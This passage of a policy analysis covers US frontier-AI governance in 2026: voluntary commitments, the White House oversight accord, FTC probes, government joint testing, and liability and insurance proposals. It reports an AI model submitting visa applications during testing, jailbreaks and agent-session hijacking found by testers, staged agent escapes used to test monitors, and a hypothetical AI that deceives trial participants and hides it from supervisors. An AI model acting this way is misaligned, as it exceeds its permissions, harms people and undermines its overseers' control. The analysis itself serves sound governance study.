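Illinois soon provided a direct test, because its legislature was considering both a reward and a mandate. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) records that the shield bill, SB 3444, went back to a Senate committee on 22 May. The mandate, SB 315, which included compulsory annual audits, passed the state House unanimously, and the governor signed it on 6 July, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed SB 315.

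California's SB 813 passed the Senate 37 to 0 and the Assembly 53 to 4, according to Senator McNerney's office, but only after losing both its liability shield and its certification scheme. The votes therefore don't prove that the shield was the obstacle. Still, in both states the bill with a shield stalled or changed, and two of the companies that stood to benefit disowned the idea.

Tax credits may be easier to pass than liability shields, even if they improved safety very little, because their cost is spread over millions of taxpayers who may never hear of them. A shield harms the people an AI system injures, and consumer lawyers and campaign groups readily speak up for those people. Purchasing rules are even less visible than tax credits, since they leave government agencies with higher prices or a narrower choice of products, at the public's expense.

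## Voluntary commitments and joint testing

Voluntary commitments can be ready in weeks and cost the government almost nothing, whereas rewards need funding. Presidents Biden and Trump both used them while Congress had passed no law on frontier AI.

### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Nobody was responsible for checking whether the companies kept these commitments, which included red-teaming (attacking their own models to find dangerous behaviour), protecting model weights (the files that make up a trained model) from theft, and reporting publicly on what their models could do.

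In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and searched each company's public documents, up to the end of 2024, for evidence that the answer was yes. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple scored lowest with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier developers, averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies.

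These scores measure published evidence rather than conduct. Only one of the eight commitments was about publishing information, so a company could fulfil the other seven privately and still score badly. This matters most for the security of model weights, where eleven companies scored zero and the average was 17%, because companies have good reasons not to publish details of their security. (The paper's results section gives 23%, but the company scores it reports fit the lower figure.) Some other scores are too high. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, many of them because they made no models that produce either.

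The study also can't show what the companies would have done without the promises. Companies seem to have best kept the promises that matched their commercial interests. All sixteen reported their models' capabilities, which any company selling a product would do anyway, but only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government.

The commitments' vague wording made them hard to judge. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed on 76% of them, and Wang and colleagues attributed much of the disagreement to this vagueness. The September 2023 version also covered only models more powerful than the company's best model, so a developer could release a slightly weaker model without running any of the promised tests.

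Sixteen companies made a more demanding promise at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more signed later. Each agreed to publish a safety framework by February 2025 and not to develop or deploy any model whose risks it couldn't keep below thresholds it had set itself.

Twelve companies eventually published frameworks. Lily Stelling and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded them against 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. This is a harsh test for a young industry, but the companies' Seoul promise to stop at a threshold means little when they generally didn't specify what capability would make them pause development.

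The first prominent dispute over the Seoul commitments also showed how little anyone could do about a breach, since the commitments carried no penalties. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but published a detailed safety report only weeks later. In August, TIME reported that sixty British parliamentarians had accused the company of breaking its pledge. Google said it was keeping its commitments.

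### The White House accord of 2026

The accord of 29 September 2026 covers how a company supervises itself, which Mascellino described as having four layers. A developer should have controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and that prevent it from hacking into systems. An internal team should check that those controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator should check them again. An independent board committee should receive all their reports and make sure that problems get fixed.

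Each layer of oversight is meant to catch failures in the others. Suppose a developer has software that raises an alarm when an AI agent leaves its test environment. The internal team would stage an escape to test the alarm. The auditor would check whether the team had really run the test, and the board committee would ask why a faulty alarm had not been fixed after a month. Banks organise their risk management in much the same way.

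The September text had no deadlines, but on 3 December the companies agreed to some, which Stan listed. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee.

The accord is easier to check than the 2023 commitments because it sets dates. For example, anyone can check on 1 January whether Meta has an auditor. But the accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work, none of the dated commitments requires a company to publish its auditor's findings, and each company writes its own minimum standards. A company could therefore meet every deadline while giving its auditor very little to do.

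| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | White House, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Companies** | 7 at first, later 16 | 16 at first, later 20 | 6 |
| **Main promise** | Test models, protect weights, report publicly | Publish a safety framework, and hold back a model that is too risky | Internal controls, a checking team, an outside auditor, a board committee |
| **Dates** | None | February 2025 for the framework | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 |
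| **Who checks** | Nobody | Nobody | An auditor the company hires |
| **Penalty** | None | None | None |

Microsoft and Amazon made the 2023 commitments but are not among the six signatories of the accord. Trump called it "morally binding". Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced any means of enforcing it. The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the accord "a start".

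### What can make a promise hold

Breaking a voluntary commitment can cost a developer money even if there is no formal penalty. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that a developer has promised a test that will delay a release and cost it $60 million. If it skips the test, there is a 30% chance that the public finds out, and the developer would then lose $100 million as customers and staff leave. The expected loss from skipping the test is therefore $30 million, which is less than the cost of the test, so the risk to the developer's reputation isn't enough reason to keep the promise.

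Fear of legislation adds to the expected cost of the breach. If the breach would raise the chance of a strict new law by two percentage points, and the law would cost the developer $1 billion, the expected cost rises by $20 million to $50 million, and the developer still skips the test. If there is also a 10% chance that a consumer protection agency takes action costing the company $200 million, the expected cost rises by another $20 million to $70 million, and the developer runs the test.

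One weakness of threatening developers with a law is that it would apply to all of them, not just the one whose breach of a voluntary commitment prompted it. Suppose the law would cost each of six companies $1 billion, and a breach by one company makes the law 2 percentage points more likely. The breach costs the industry $120 million in expected losses, but the company that commits it takes only its own $20 million into account. The other five bear the remaining $100 million, so they have a reason to police it, which is one argument for an industry association that can punish its members.

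The threat also has to be believable. In September 2026, a Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 73% of Americans worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Such public concern should worry a company that breaks its commitments. But Trump opposes federal legislation, and the same article reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given $25 million to a political committee aligned with Trump. State laws and the bills pending in Congress probably do more than the White House to make the threat believable.

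The administration has also made demands without waiting for a statute. In October, a State Department spokesman said that an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during testing. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the incident prompted the first action by the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which told the whole industry to report and fix such incidents immediately. The task force warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Companies that depend on the government for contracts and goodwill may obey such an order whatever its legal basis, but they can't be sure what it requires or whether the next administration will care.

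### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

Consumer protection law is the nearest thing to a legal penalty for breaking a voluntary promise. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. Under its long-standing policy, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that affects the consumer's decisions. A developer that advertised outside testing and then skipped it might have made a deceptive claim, a risk it could have avoided by never promising the testing.

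*AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reported the day after the accord that the FTC was investigating both companies. The agency sent each company a civil subpoena more than 50 pages long on 14 October. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reported that the agency asked for marketing materials as well as documents on security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Asking for both makes sense, because proving deception means comparing what a company told its customers with what it did.

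Twelve days later the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which was selling shares to the public for the first time, said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models. The FTC had therefore created a risk that Anthropic disclosed to investors, even though the agency had no AI safety statute to enforce.

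FTC enforcement of voluntary commitments is likely to have limited effect. Deception law protects people who rely on a claim, and customers seldom rely on claims about risks to strangers. The FTC's power over unfair practices reaches further, but the agency still has to show substantial injury to consumers. A first violation also usually leads to an order, with fines only if the company breaks it. Facebook settled with the FTC over its privacy promises in 2011 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating that settlement. AI could change a great deal during a similar eight-year delay.

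Politics may also distort the incentive. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, which negotiated the accord's deadlines with the companies under investigation. Anthropic warned investors that it would probably continue to receive disproportionate government scrutiny. If a company believes the FTC's attention depends on the company's standing with the White House, it won't see keeping its safety promises as much protection.

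### Evidence from the chemical industry

The American chemical industry has tried both a government-run and an industry-run voluntary programme, and researchers could measure the results because factories were already reporting to the Toxics Release Inventory.

In 1991 the Environmental Protection Agency invited about 8,000 companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals. The programme, called 33/50, aimed for a 33% reduction by 1992 and 50% by 1995. About 1,300 companies joined. Total releases reached the 50% target in 1994, a year early, and the agency called the programme a success.

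The headline figure exaggerates what the promises achieved. The agency measured reductions from 1988, three years before it invited anyone to join, and included reductions by companies that never joined. Madhu Khanna and Lisa Damon (1999), in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, corrected for companies choosing whether to take part, and still estimated that chemical companies in the programme cut their releases by 28% more than they otherwise would have. But Shanti Gamper-Rabindran (2006) left out two ozone-depleting chemicals that the law was already phasing out, and found that joining the programme had no benefit in the chemical industry. Martina Vidovic and Neha Khanna (2007), in *Can Voluntary Pollution Prevention Programs Fulfill Their Promises?*, concluded that the participants' reductions mostly continued a trend that had started before they joined.

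The chemical industry's programme, Responsible Care, began in the United States in 1988, after the Bhopal disaster. The main trade association required its members to adopt codes on pollution, accidents and other matters, but for years no outsider checked whether they complied, and the association didn't expel those that fell short. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation without Sanctions*, found that members improved more slowly than non-members. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Heavily polluting companies may have joined to improve their reputation and then put less effort into reducing pollution.

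But the same two researchers estimated in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013) that Responsible Care prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69%. One plausible explanation is that the codes helped companies prevent accidents they already wanted to avoid, because an explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours.

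If that explanation is right, voluntary commitments should work better for some AI risks than for others. A developer suffers directly when somebody steals its model weights or its agents damage its own systems, so it has reason to follow good advice on preventing both. It bears much less of the harm when a stranger uses its model to design a weapon. A promise to prevent that kind of harm, without sanctions, seems more likely to repeat Responsible Care's record on pollution.

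Sanctions can also affect which companies join a voluntary programme. In *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection* (2003), Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared trade association programmes and found that Responsible Care attracted the more polluting companies, while a forestry programme that expelled members for breaking its rules attracted the cleaner ones. The White House accord has no procedure for removing a signatory.

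### How joint testing works

Joint testing involves someone outside the company, which none of the voluntary commitments of 2023 and 2024 reliably did. The US testing centre signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, and later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the announcement by the centre's parent institute, NIST, reports that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, including some of models that were still unreleased.

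Developers often give the centre versions of a model with the safeguards reduced or removed. If an ordinary model refuses to tell a tester how to make a nerve agent, the tester learns that the safeguards worked but not whether the model could have given a correct answer. Someone who steals the model or gets around its safeguards could obtain any such answer. Testers therefore need to measure the model's abilities without the safeguards, and attack the safeguards separately to see how long they last.

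Experts from across the government can take part, and the agreements allow for classified testing. A developer may not be able to tell whether its model's instructions for a weapon would work, because the government experts who know hold security clearances and can't explain what they know. Shavell asks who understands the risk best. In this case, the developer and the government each understand part of it, and joint testing combines their knowledge.

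The developer gets the findings and decides what to do about them. NIST described the result as "voluntary product improvements". Britain's AI Security Institute works on a similar basis, testing models that companies agree to give it access to. Neither body can require access to a model, set the length of a test or stop a release.

At a summit in Britain in November 2023, leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. Politico reported the following April that most of them had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute pre-release access.

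### What the tests have changed

The best-documented results of joint testing are fixes to safeguards. In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to Build More Secure AI Systems* (2025), OpenAI reported that the US centre's testers found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. The testers could take control of the agent's session about half the time by combining these flaws with a trick that hijacks the AI model. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day. The British institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on ways to get around its safeguards against biological misuse, and OpenAI changed the product in response to some of them.

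Anthropic gave a similar account in September 2025. Government testers found a universal jailbreak, a method of getting the model to answer almost any forbidden question. The jailbreak didn't depend on a single bug, and Anthropic redesigned part of its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack. Both accounts come from companies describing their own good behaviour, but the details are specific and the testers' employers could contradict them.

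In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the British institute said it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. But the expert time needed to find one for biological misuse rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. Some of that improvement may have come from causes other than the government's tests, and it didn't happen at every company.

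Cases where a government test delayed or stopped a release are much harder to find. When the two institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, they found that known jailbreaks routinely got past its safeguards. Anthropic released the model, and the institutes published their report about four weeks later. The case shows that the developer decides whether to release a model. Anthropic's decision may have been reasonable, since every competing model had the same weakness and this one wasn't especially dangerous.

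ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, reported that the US centre had since stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader. One director lasted only days in April, and the replacement left after a few months. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. Two former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared this would let politics influence the findings, while others thought being closer to the president might bring the centre more money and influence.

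OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more funding and support, even though a company can easily tolerate a weak testing partner. Developers benefit from free expert testing, and perhaps also from being able to tell customers that the government has examined a model.

### The testing framework nobody can read

Trump's June 2026 order called for a framework to govern voluntary reviews of AI models before release. The order gave the government no authority to approve or block a model, as Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) explained. The White House finished the framework by its 1 August deadline but then declined to publish it.

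The government showed selected companies the text of its AI framework at a meeting in early August but didn't let them scan or photograph it, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines*. Sources told Axios that the framework had no process for reporting incidents to the public and left open how to define the models it covered. One source said the government was in effect telling developers they would know a frontier model when they were making one.

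The government has good reason to keep its test questions secret, because developers could train their models to pass them, and details of a weapons test might help an attacker. But neither reason justifies withholding the definition of a covered model or which officials receive one. More than two dozen organisations from the left and the right asked for the framework's release in September, as Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*. The administration later refused to hand over key documents to the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for them, even though the two sides had reached an agreement, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

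Secrecy also helps the largest companies. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) points out that the White House largely left developers of open-source models out of the preview. A small developer can't prepare for a review it has never seen described. And because outsiders don't know what the companies agreed to, they can't tell when a company skips a step, so the risk of reputational damage can't help enforce the promise.

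### Sharing information between rivals

Developers can also warn each other. If Google discovers a new way to trick models into giving dangerous answers, the same trick may well work on OpenAI's models, and both companies are safer if Google passes it on. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities.

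Wang and colleagues found evidence that nine of the sixteen companies shared information with other companies, but only seven belonged to a body that the researchers could confirm exchanged information about risks. Most of those seven qualified as members of the Forum. All sixteen belonged to a consortium run by the US testing institute, but the researchers couldn't tell whether its members discussed risks there.

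A company risks little by sharing a trick that exploits a weakness in AI models, because it can fix its own model first. Sharing news of a dangerous capability is harder, since rivals may learn from it what a new training method can do. Under competition law, companies can usually exchange security warnings, but an agreement to delay their releases might look like a cartel restricting supply. Lawyers are therefore most likely to advise against the kind of cooperation that would matter most in a race between developers, unless the government gives it legal protection.

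### Speed against competition

The strongest argument for voluntary measures is that they usually take effect sooner than laws. The accord's signatories agreed to hire auditors within about three months of signing. Illinois, the only one of the three states to require audits, won't require them until January 2028. Companies can also correct voluntary measures quickly, and can try different methods before a legislature picks one. Voluntary testing agreements have already given government experts access to models without safeguards and to engineers willing to explain them. A law could require the same access, but a company that cooperated only because it had to might supply the model and very little help.

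That argument is convincing for measures that cost a developer little or benefit it directly, but competition can undermine promises that become expensive to keep. If a test costs $60 million and is worth $70 million to a developer, the developer would still skip it if the delay also lost it $50 million of business to a rival.

Developers have openly said they reason this way. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones. When Anthropic loosened its unilateral commitments in February 2026, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that such commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. There is also evidence of pressure inside companies. Duball cited a New York Times report that OpenAI's executives had pushed for faster model testing and that staff warnings about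 security went unheeded for months before the Hugging Face break-in.

A company that makes its promise depend on what rivals do is at least being honest, and such promises could be useful if they also committed each company to keep its strict safeguards for as long as the others did. The accord's common deadlines are a small step towards that. For anything more demanding than hiring an auditor, each company would need proof that the others were keeping their side. Under the accord, only the auditors will have seen that proof, and each company chose its own.

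## Making developers pay for harm

Liability applies to a developer whether or not it has promised anything. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). He and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, argue that existing liability laws would work better than new rules. Legal experts doubt those laws are strong enough (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). Few precedents settle who pays when an AI agent causes damage, or how careful its developer has to be.

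### What "blanket" liability means

Blanket liability would make a developer pay for every harm its model contributed to, even if the developer had been careful or someone else had misused the model. If a burglar used a chatbot's advice to force a window, the developer would owe the householder for what was stolen. The main American proposals are all narrower. Some require the victim to prove carelessness or a defect, while others require no such proof but cover only certain harms.

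The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (ARCH Act, 2026), a model bill for states, would make frontier developers pay for catastrophic harm regardless of fault. They couldn't defend themselves by saying that the model had acted on its own. The bill defines catastrophic harm as at least 100 deaths, 500 substantial injuries or illnesses, more than $1 billion of property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

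The bill could apply to more than rare disasters, because it adds up deaths over twelve months across all of a developer's models. A hundred unconnected suicides in a year might qualify if the families could show that the company's chatbots had caused them. California's SB 53, by contrast, counts only the victims of a single incident. Under the bill, if 99 people died, their families would have to prove negligence or a defect, but one more death would remove that requirement for all the families.

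### One claim under three doctrines

Suppose a start-up sells a security-testing agent that runs on a frontier developer's model. A criminal uses the agent to break into a hospital's network and shut it down. An ambulance has to drive to a more distant hospital, and the patient dies on the way. Nobody can find the criminal and the start-up has almost no money, so the patient's family sues the developer.

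| | What the family must prove about the developer | What they must prove about the death | Does a careful developer pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Negligence** | It failed to take reasonable care | Reasonable care would probably have prevented it | No |
| **Product liability** | It sold a product with a defective design or inadequate warnings | The defect probably caused it | Rarely, since a careful design is seldom defective |
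| **Strict liability for dangerous activities** | It carried on an abnormally dangerous activity | The activity probably caused it | Yes |

In a negligence case, the family has to say what a reasonable developer would have done differently. They might argue for a filter that recognises attacks on hospitals. The court would have to decide what the filter would have cost, how well it would have worked, and whether leaving it out was careless if rivals had none either. Shavell pointed out that strict liability spares courts this work, because they only need to measure the harm.

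The family starts with very little evidence. In a summary of the ARCH Act, the Future of Life Institute (2026) called proving negligence or a defect "an impossible burden" when developers keep their design and training choices inside their labs. That overstates the problem, because a court can order a company to hand over documents. But the family would need expensive experts to interpret them, and few lawyers would take that on for a single death.

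Causation may be even harder to prove. Suppose experts agree that 50 out of 100 such attacks succeed with this model, that 30 would have succeeded if the model had had the filter, and that 20 would have succeeded with no AI model at all. The developer's carelessness in leaving out the filter therefore caused 20 of the 50 successful attacks, or 40%. Civil courts usually require proof that the carelessness more likely than not caused the harm, so the family loses and the developer pays nothing.

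Strict liability changes the comparison because the relevant activity is supplying the model. Without the model, 30 of the 50 successful attacks, or 60%, would have failed, so the family recovers full damages. But if a rival sold a similar model, the developer could argue that the criminal would have used that one. Every company in the market could make the same argument, even under strict liability.

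The developer will also blame the criminal. Courts often treat a deliberate crime as breaking the chain of causation between an earlier mistake and the harm, unless the crime was foreseeable. The developer's safety framework may weaken this defense, since a company that publishes its plan for preventing cyberattacks can hardly argue that one was unforeseeable. Courts have also sometimes imposed strict liability despite a crime. In 1978 Alaska's Supreme Court held a company strictly liable after thieves blew up its explosives store to hide a theft. Other courts might not extend that reasoning to software.

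In a product liability case, the family must first persuade the court that a model is a product, which the law traditionally understood as a physical object. They must then identify a defect, usually by describing a safer design that the developer could reasonably have used. The developer would reply that the proposed filter also blocks hospital staff who are testing their own defences. The UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* adds that a system may keep changing after release, so it may not have a fixed design to judge. Lawyers often call product liability "strict", but a dispute over design is much like one over whether the developer took reasonable care.

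The strictest liability doctrine covers activities such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. *Your AI Breaks It?*, by law professor Gabriel Weil, compares these activities with frontier AI. The law calls an activity abnormally dangerous if it is uncommon and can create large risks even when people carry it out carefully. AI use is common, with more than a billion users, but only a handful of companies train frontier models. A judge rather than a jury would decide which of these facts matters, though a legislature could settle the question with a one-sentence law.

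If the agent had attacked the hospital without instructions, the developer couldn't blame a criminal, but there would be other gaps in the law. The main American hacking law requires proof of intent, which is difficult to apply to software. Stanciuc reported Weil's warning that an agent might do something a person could be prosecuted for, yet nobody would be responsible under current law. Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm was more confident about civil courts at a Senate hearing covered in Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). He called the common law "flexible and adaptable enough" for new situations, but still urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers. The two views are compatible, because a careless developer may be liable for negligence even if nobody committed a crime.

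### Who pays, and what happens with open models

In most American states, a victim can collect the full damages from any one of several responsible parties, as Weil explained in the podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (AXRP, 2024). That party can then try to recover the others' shares. Suppose the family's damages are $5 million and the jury assigns 30% of the responsibility to the developer. Because the start-up and the criminal can't pay, the developer owes the whole $5 million. In a state where each party owes only its own share, the developer owes $1.5 million and the family can't collect the other $3.5 million.

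A developer's contracts may require its business customers to cover its legal costs, even though they have little ability to test or fix the model. The ARCH Act would make such clauses unenforceable for the harms it covers. It would also exempt those customers from the Act's strict liability, but they could still face ordinary lawsuits.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make the family's case harder at every step. The developer can't see who is using the model or withdraw it, and users can remove its safeguards. The family may not be able to prove which model the criminal used. If someone else has changed the model, the developer can also argue that it is no longer the developer's product. The Future of Life Institute's (2026) second, milder model bill, which is based on product liability, would allow that defense only if the alteration was both substantial and unforeseeable.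 Removing safeguards is now so common that few developers could call it unforeseeable. The ARCH Act would hold a developer liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes for five years after it released the weights.

### Weil's proposal

Strict liability makes developers pay for harm even when they were careful, but it can't make them pay more than they own. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that this limit is decisive for AI, because most of the expected harm comes from catastrophes too large to compensate. Weil proposes adding punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's own loss, when a small accident reveals that a much larger one could have happened. The developer would then pay for the catastrophe it risked while it still has money and the courts still work.

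In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) describes a hypothetical AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants suffer $100,000 of harm each. The jury concludes that a system willing to do this had a 0.2% chance of causing a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion on average. The expected cost is therefore $2 billion, which is divided among the participants as punitive damages. Each receives $20 million on top of $100,000 in compensation.

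The general formula comes from Weil, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

*S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)*

*S* is the punitive award to one plaintiff. *N* is the expected harm from uninsurable catastrophes, judged by what the developer knew or should have known when it trained or released the model. *CP* is the plaintiff's own loss, and *CT* is the total harm the developer could expect to cause that is small enough to be paid for. In the drug trial, *N* is $2 billion and each participant suffers a hundredth of the payable harm, so each punitive award is $20 million.

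The last fraction is meant to encourage the precautions that most reduce catastrophic risk. *EP* measures how much precautions against the plaintiff's kind of injury also reduce that risk. If precautions that halved this kind of injury would also halve the risk of catastrophe, *EP* is 1. If they would cut that risk by only 10%, *EP* is 0.2. *EA* is the average value of this measure across all the injuries.

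Suppose the system deceived 50 of the participants, while the other 50 were harmed by an ordinary dosing error. If *EP* is 1 for the deceived group and 0.2 for the other, the average is 0.6. Each deceived participant receives about $33.3 million in punitive damages, and each of the others receives about $6.7 million. The total is still $2 billion, but the developer now has more reason to prevent deception than dosing errors.

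The formula defines *CT* as expected harm, but Weil also suggests that juries could simply measure the harm that the system has done. The two differ if the warning accident might never have happened. Suppose the drug trial had only a 10% chance of going wrong. An award of $2 billion would then cost the developer $200 million on average, a tenth of the risk it created. To charge for the whole risk, the award would have to be $20 billion. If the chance was 2%, it would have to be $100 billion, which a developer with assets of $50 billion couldn't pay. This is why the scheme works badly when such warnings are unlikely, a limit Weil accepts.

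### Objections and replies

Nobody can say whether the chance of catastrophe in the drug trial was 0.02%, 0.2% or 2%, and the award could range from $200 million to $20 billion depending on the answer. Weil replies that every policy for reducing AI risk depends on such an estimate, including a regulator's decision about how strict to be. A jury at least makes its estimate after seeing how the system failed. Weil also thinks jury estimates don't need to be precise as long as they aren't biased in one direction, because developers respond to the damages they expect on average.

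The first part of this reply is convincing, but the second is weaker because a developer can't pay more than it has. If one jury in fifty awarded $100 billion and the rest awarded nothing, the average award would be the correct $2 billion, but a developer with $50 billion would expect to pay only $1 billion. Juries may also be biased, since people tend to think an accident was more predictable once it has happened.

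Existing law is a more immediate obstacle. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which the victims of an AI accident could seldom prove. The US Supreme Court also said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. Weil's award is 200 times the compensation. At nine times the compensation, the participants in the drug trial would share $90 million, or 4.5% of the $2 billion risk.

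Weil says state courts or legislatures could drop the recklessness requirement and that some precedents allow high multiples. The strongest is probably *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), in which the Supreme Court upheld punitive damages 526 times the compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more harm than it did, which is close to Weil's reasoning. But the defendant had acted in bad faith, and no legislature can remove the constitutional limit.

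Other critics worry that liability would discourage useful work. Suppose a new model would bring society $5 billion in benefits and $2 billion in expected harm, and its developer would keep only $1 billion of the benefits. If the developer had to pay for all the harm, it would cancel the model, even though releasing it would leave society $3 billion better off. Weil would solve this by rewarding the benefits with grants, tax credits or prizes, instead of letting developers ignore the risks. That is the right answer in theory, but a legislature could easily pass the liability without the subsidies.

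Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, whose article Weil was answering, see liability mainly as a way to fill gaps until regulation is in place. Weil thinks regulators can enforce established safety practices but can't make companies discover better ones. Negligence has the same weakness, since a court won't usually blame a company for not using a method nobody has invented. Strict liability gives the developer a reason to look for better methods.

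Liability also gives developers a reason to prevent small accidents that would serve as warnings, even if doing so makes catastrophe no less likely. Replying to this point in the comments on *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil agreed that it was a real problem and said it made the *EP* term especially important. A developer that prevented some of these accidents without reducing the underlying risk would face fewer but larger awards. If it prevented all of them, it would pay nothing until a catastrophe occurred.

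Weil's scheme can't cover every way a developer contributes to harm. If one company publishes a powerful model, foreign labs learn from it, and another company then rushes out an unsafe product to stay ahead, no court would make the first company pay for the harm. The scheme may also fail to hold foreign developers liable unless countries agree to enforce each other's judgments.

### What insurance would add

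Weil proposes compulsory insurance for developers that underestimate their own risks, with the required amount increasing with a model's dangerous capabilities. Suppose a developer puts the yearly chance of a $10 billion accident at 0.1%, and its insurer puts it at 1%. By the developer's estimate, a safeguard that halves the risk is worth $5 million a year, so it would refuse to spend $30 million on it. The insurer would charge at least $100 million for full cover but take $50 million off for the safeguard, so the insured developer would buy it.

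The developer also pays the premium immediately, rather than after an accident that its managers may not expect to happen while they are still there. If no insurer will offer a policy the developer can afford, the developer can't release the model unless investors put up the money instead. Insurance then works much like a licence, except that a private company decides whether to grant it.

All this depends on insurers knowing something about the risk and being willing to take it. Weil said in the AXRP interview that policies tend to cover at most about $10 billion. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to sell policies that exclude AI-related claims. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for the industry, produced optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could use from January 2026.

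Insurers fear thousands of simultaneous claims more than one large claim. An executive at Aon, an insurance broker, told the Financial Times that the industry could handle a $400 million loss at one company but not an AI failure that caused 10,000 losses at once. A flaw in a popular model affects every business that uses it, whereas a burglary in one house doesn't make another burglary more likely.

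Some companies have started to sell insurance for AI risks. Armilla, a Canadian start-up, began offering policies through Lloyd's of London in 2025 that pay when an AI tool performs badly. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company links its cover to an audit of the customer's AI agents. These products could encourage better testing of everyday systems, but they aren't designed for catastrophes. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had arranged cover of up to $300 million for AI risks, which is 0.03% of the losses from a trillion-dollar disaster.

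### The nuclear precedent

America's nuclear industry faced the same problem in the 1950s, when insurers wouldn't cover a severe reactor accident. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators to buy the insurance that was available and limited their liability beyond it. Today each site carries $500 million of private cover. If an accident costs more, the owners of every reactor in the country contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Beyond that, victims depend on Congress for compensation. In 2024 Congress extended the arrangement to 2065.

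Weil opposes copying this limit on liability for AI because it would remove the developer's responsibility for the harms that matter most. Weil argues that Congress could accept that for nuclear plants because regulators know how to make a reactor safe, but nobody knows how to make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe.

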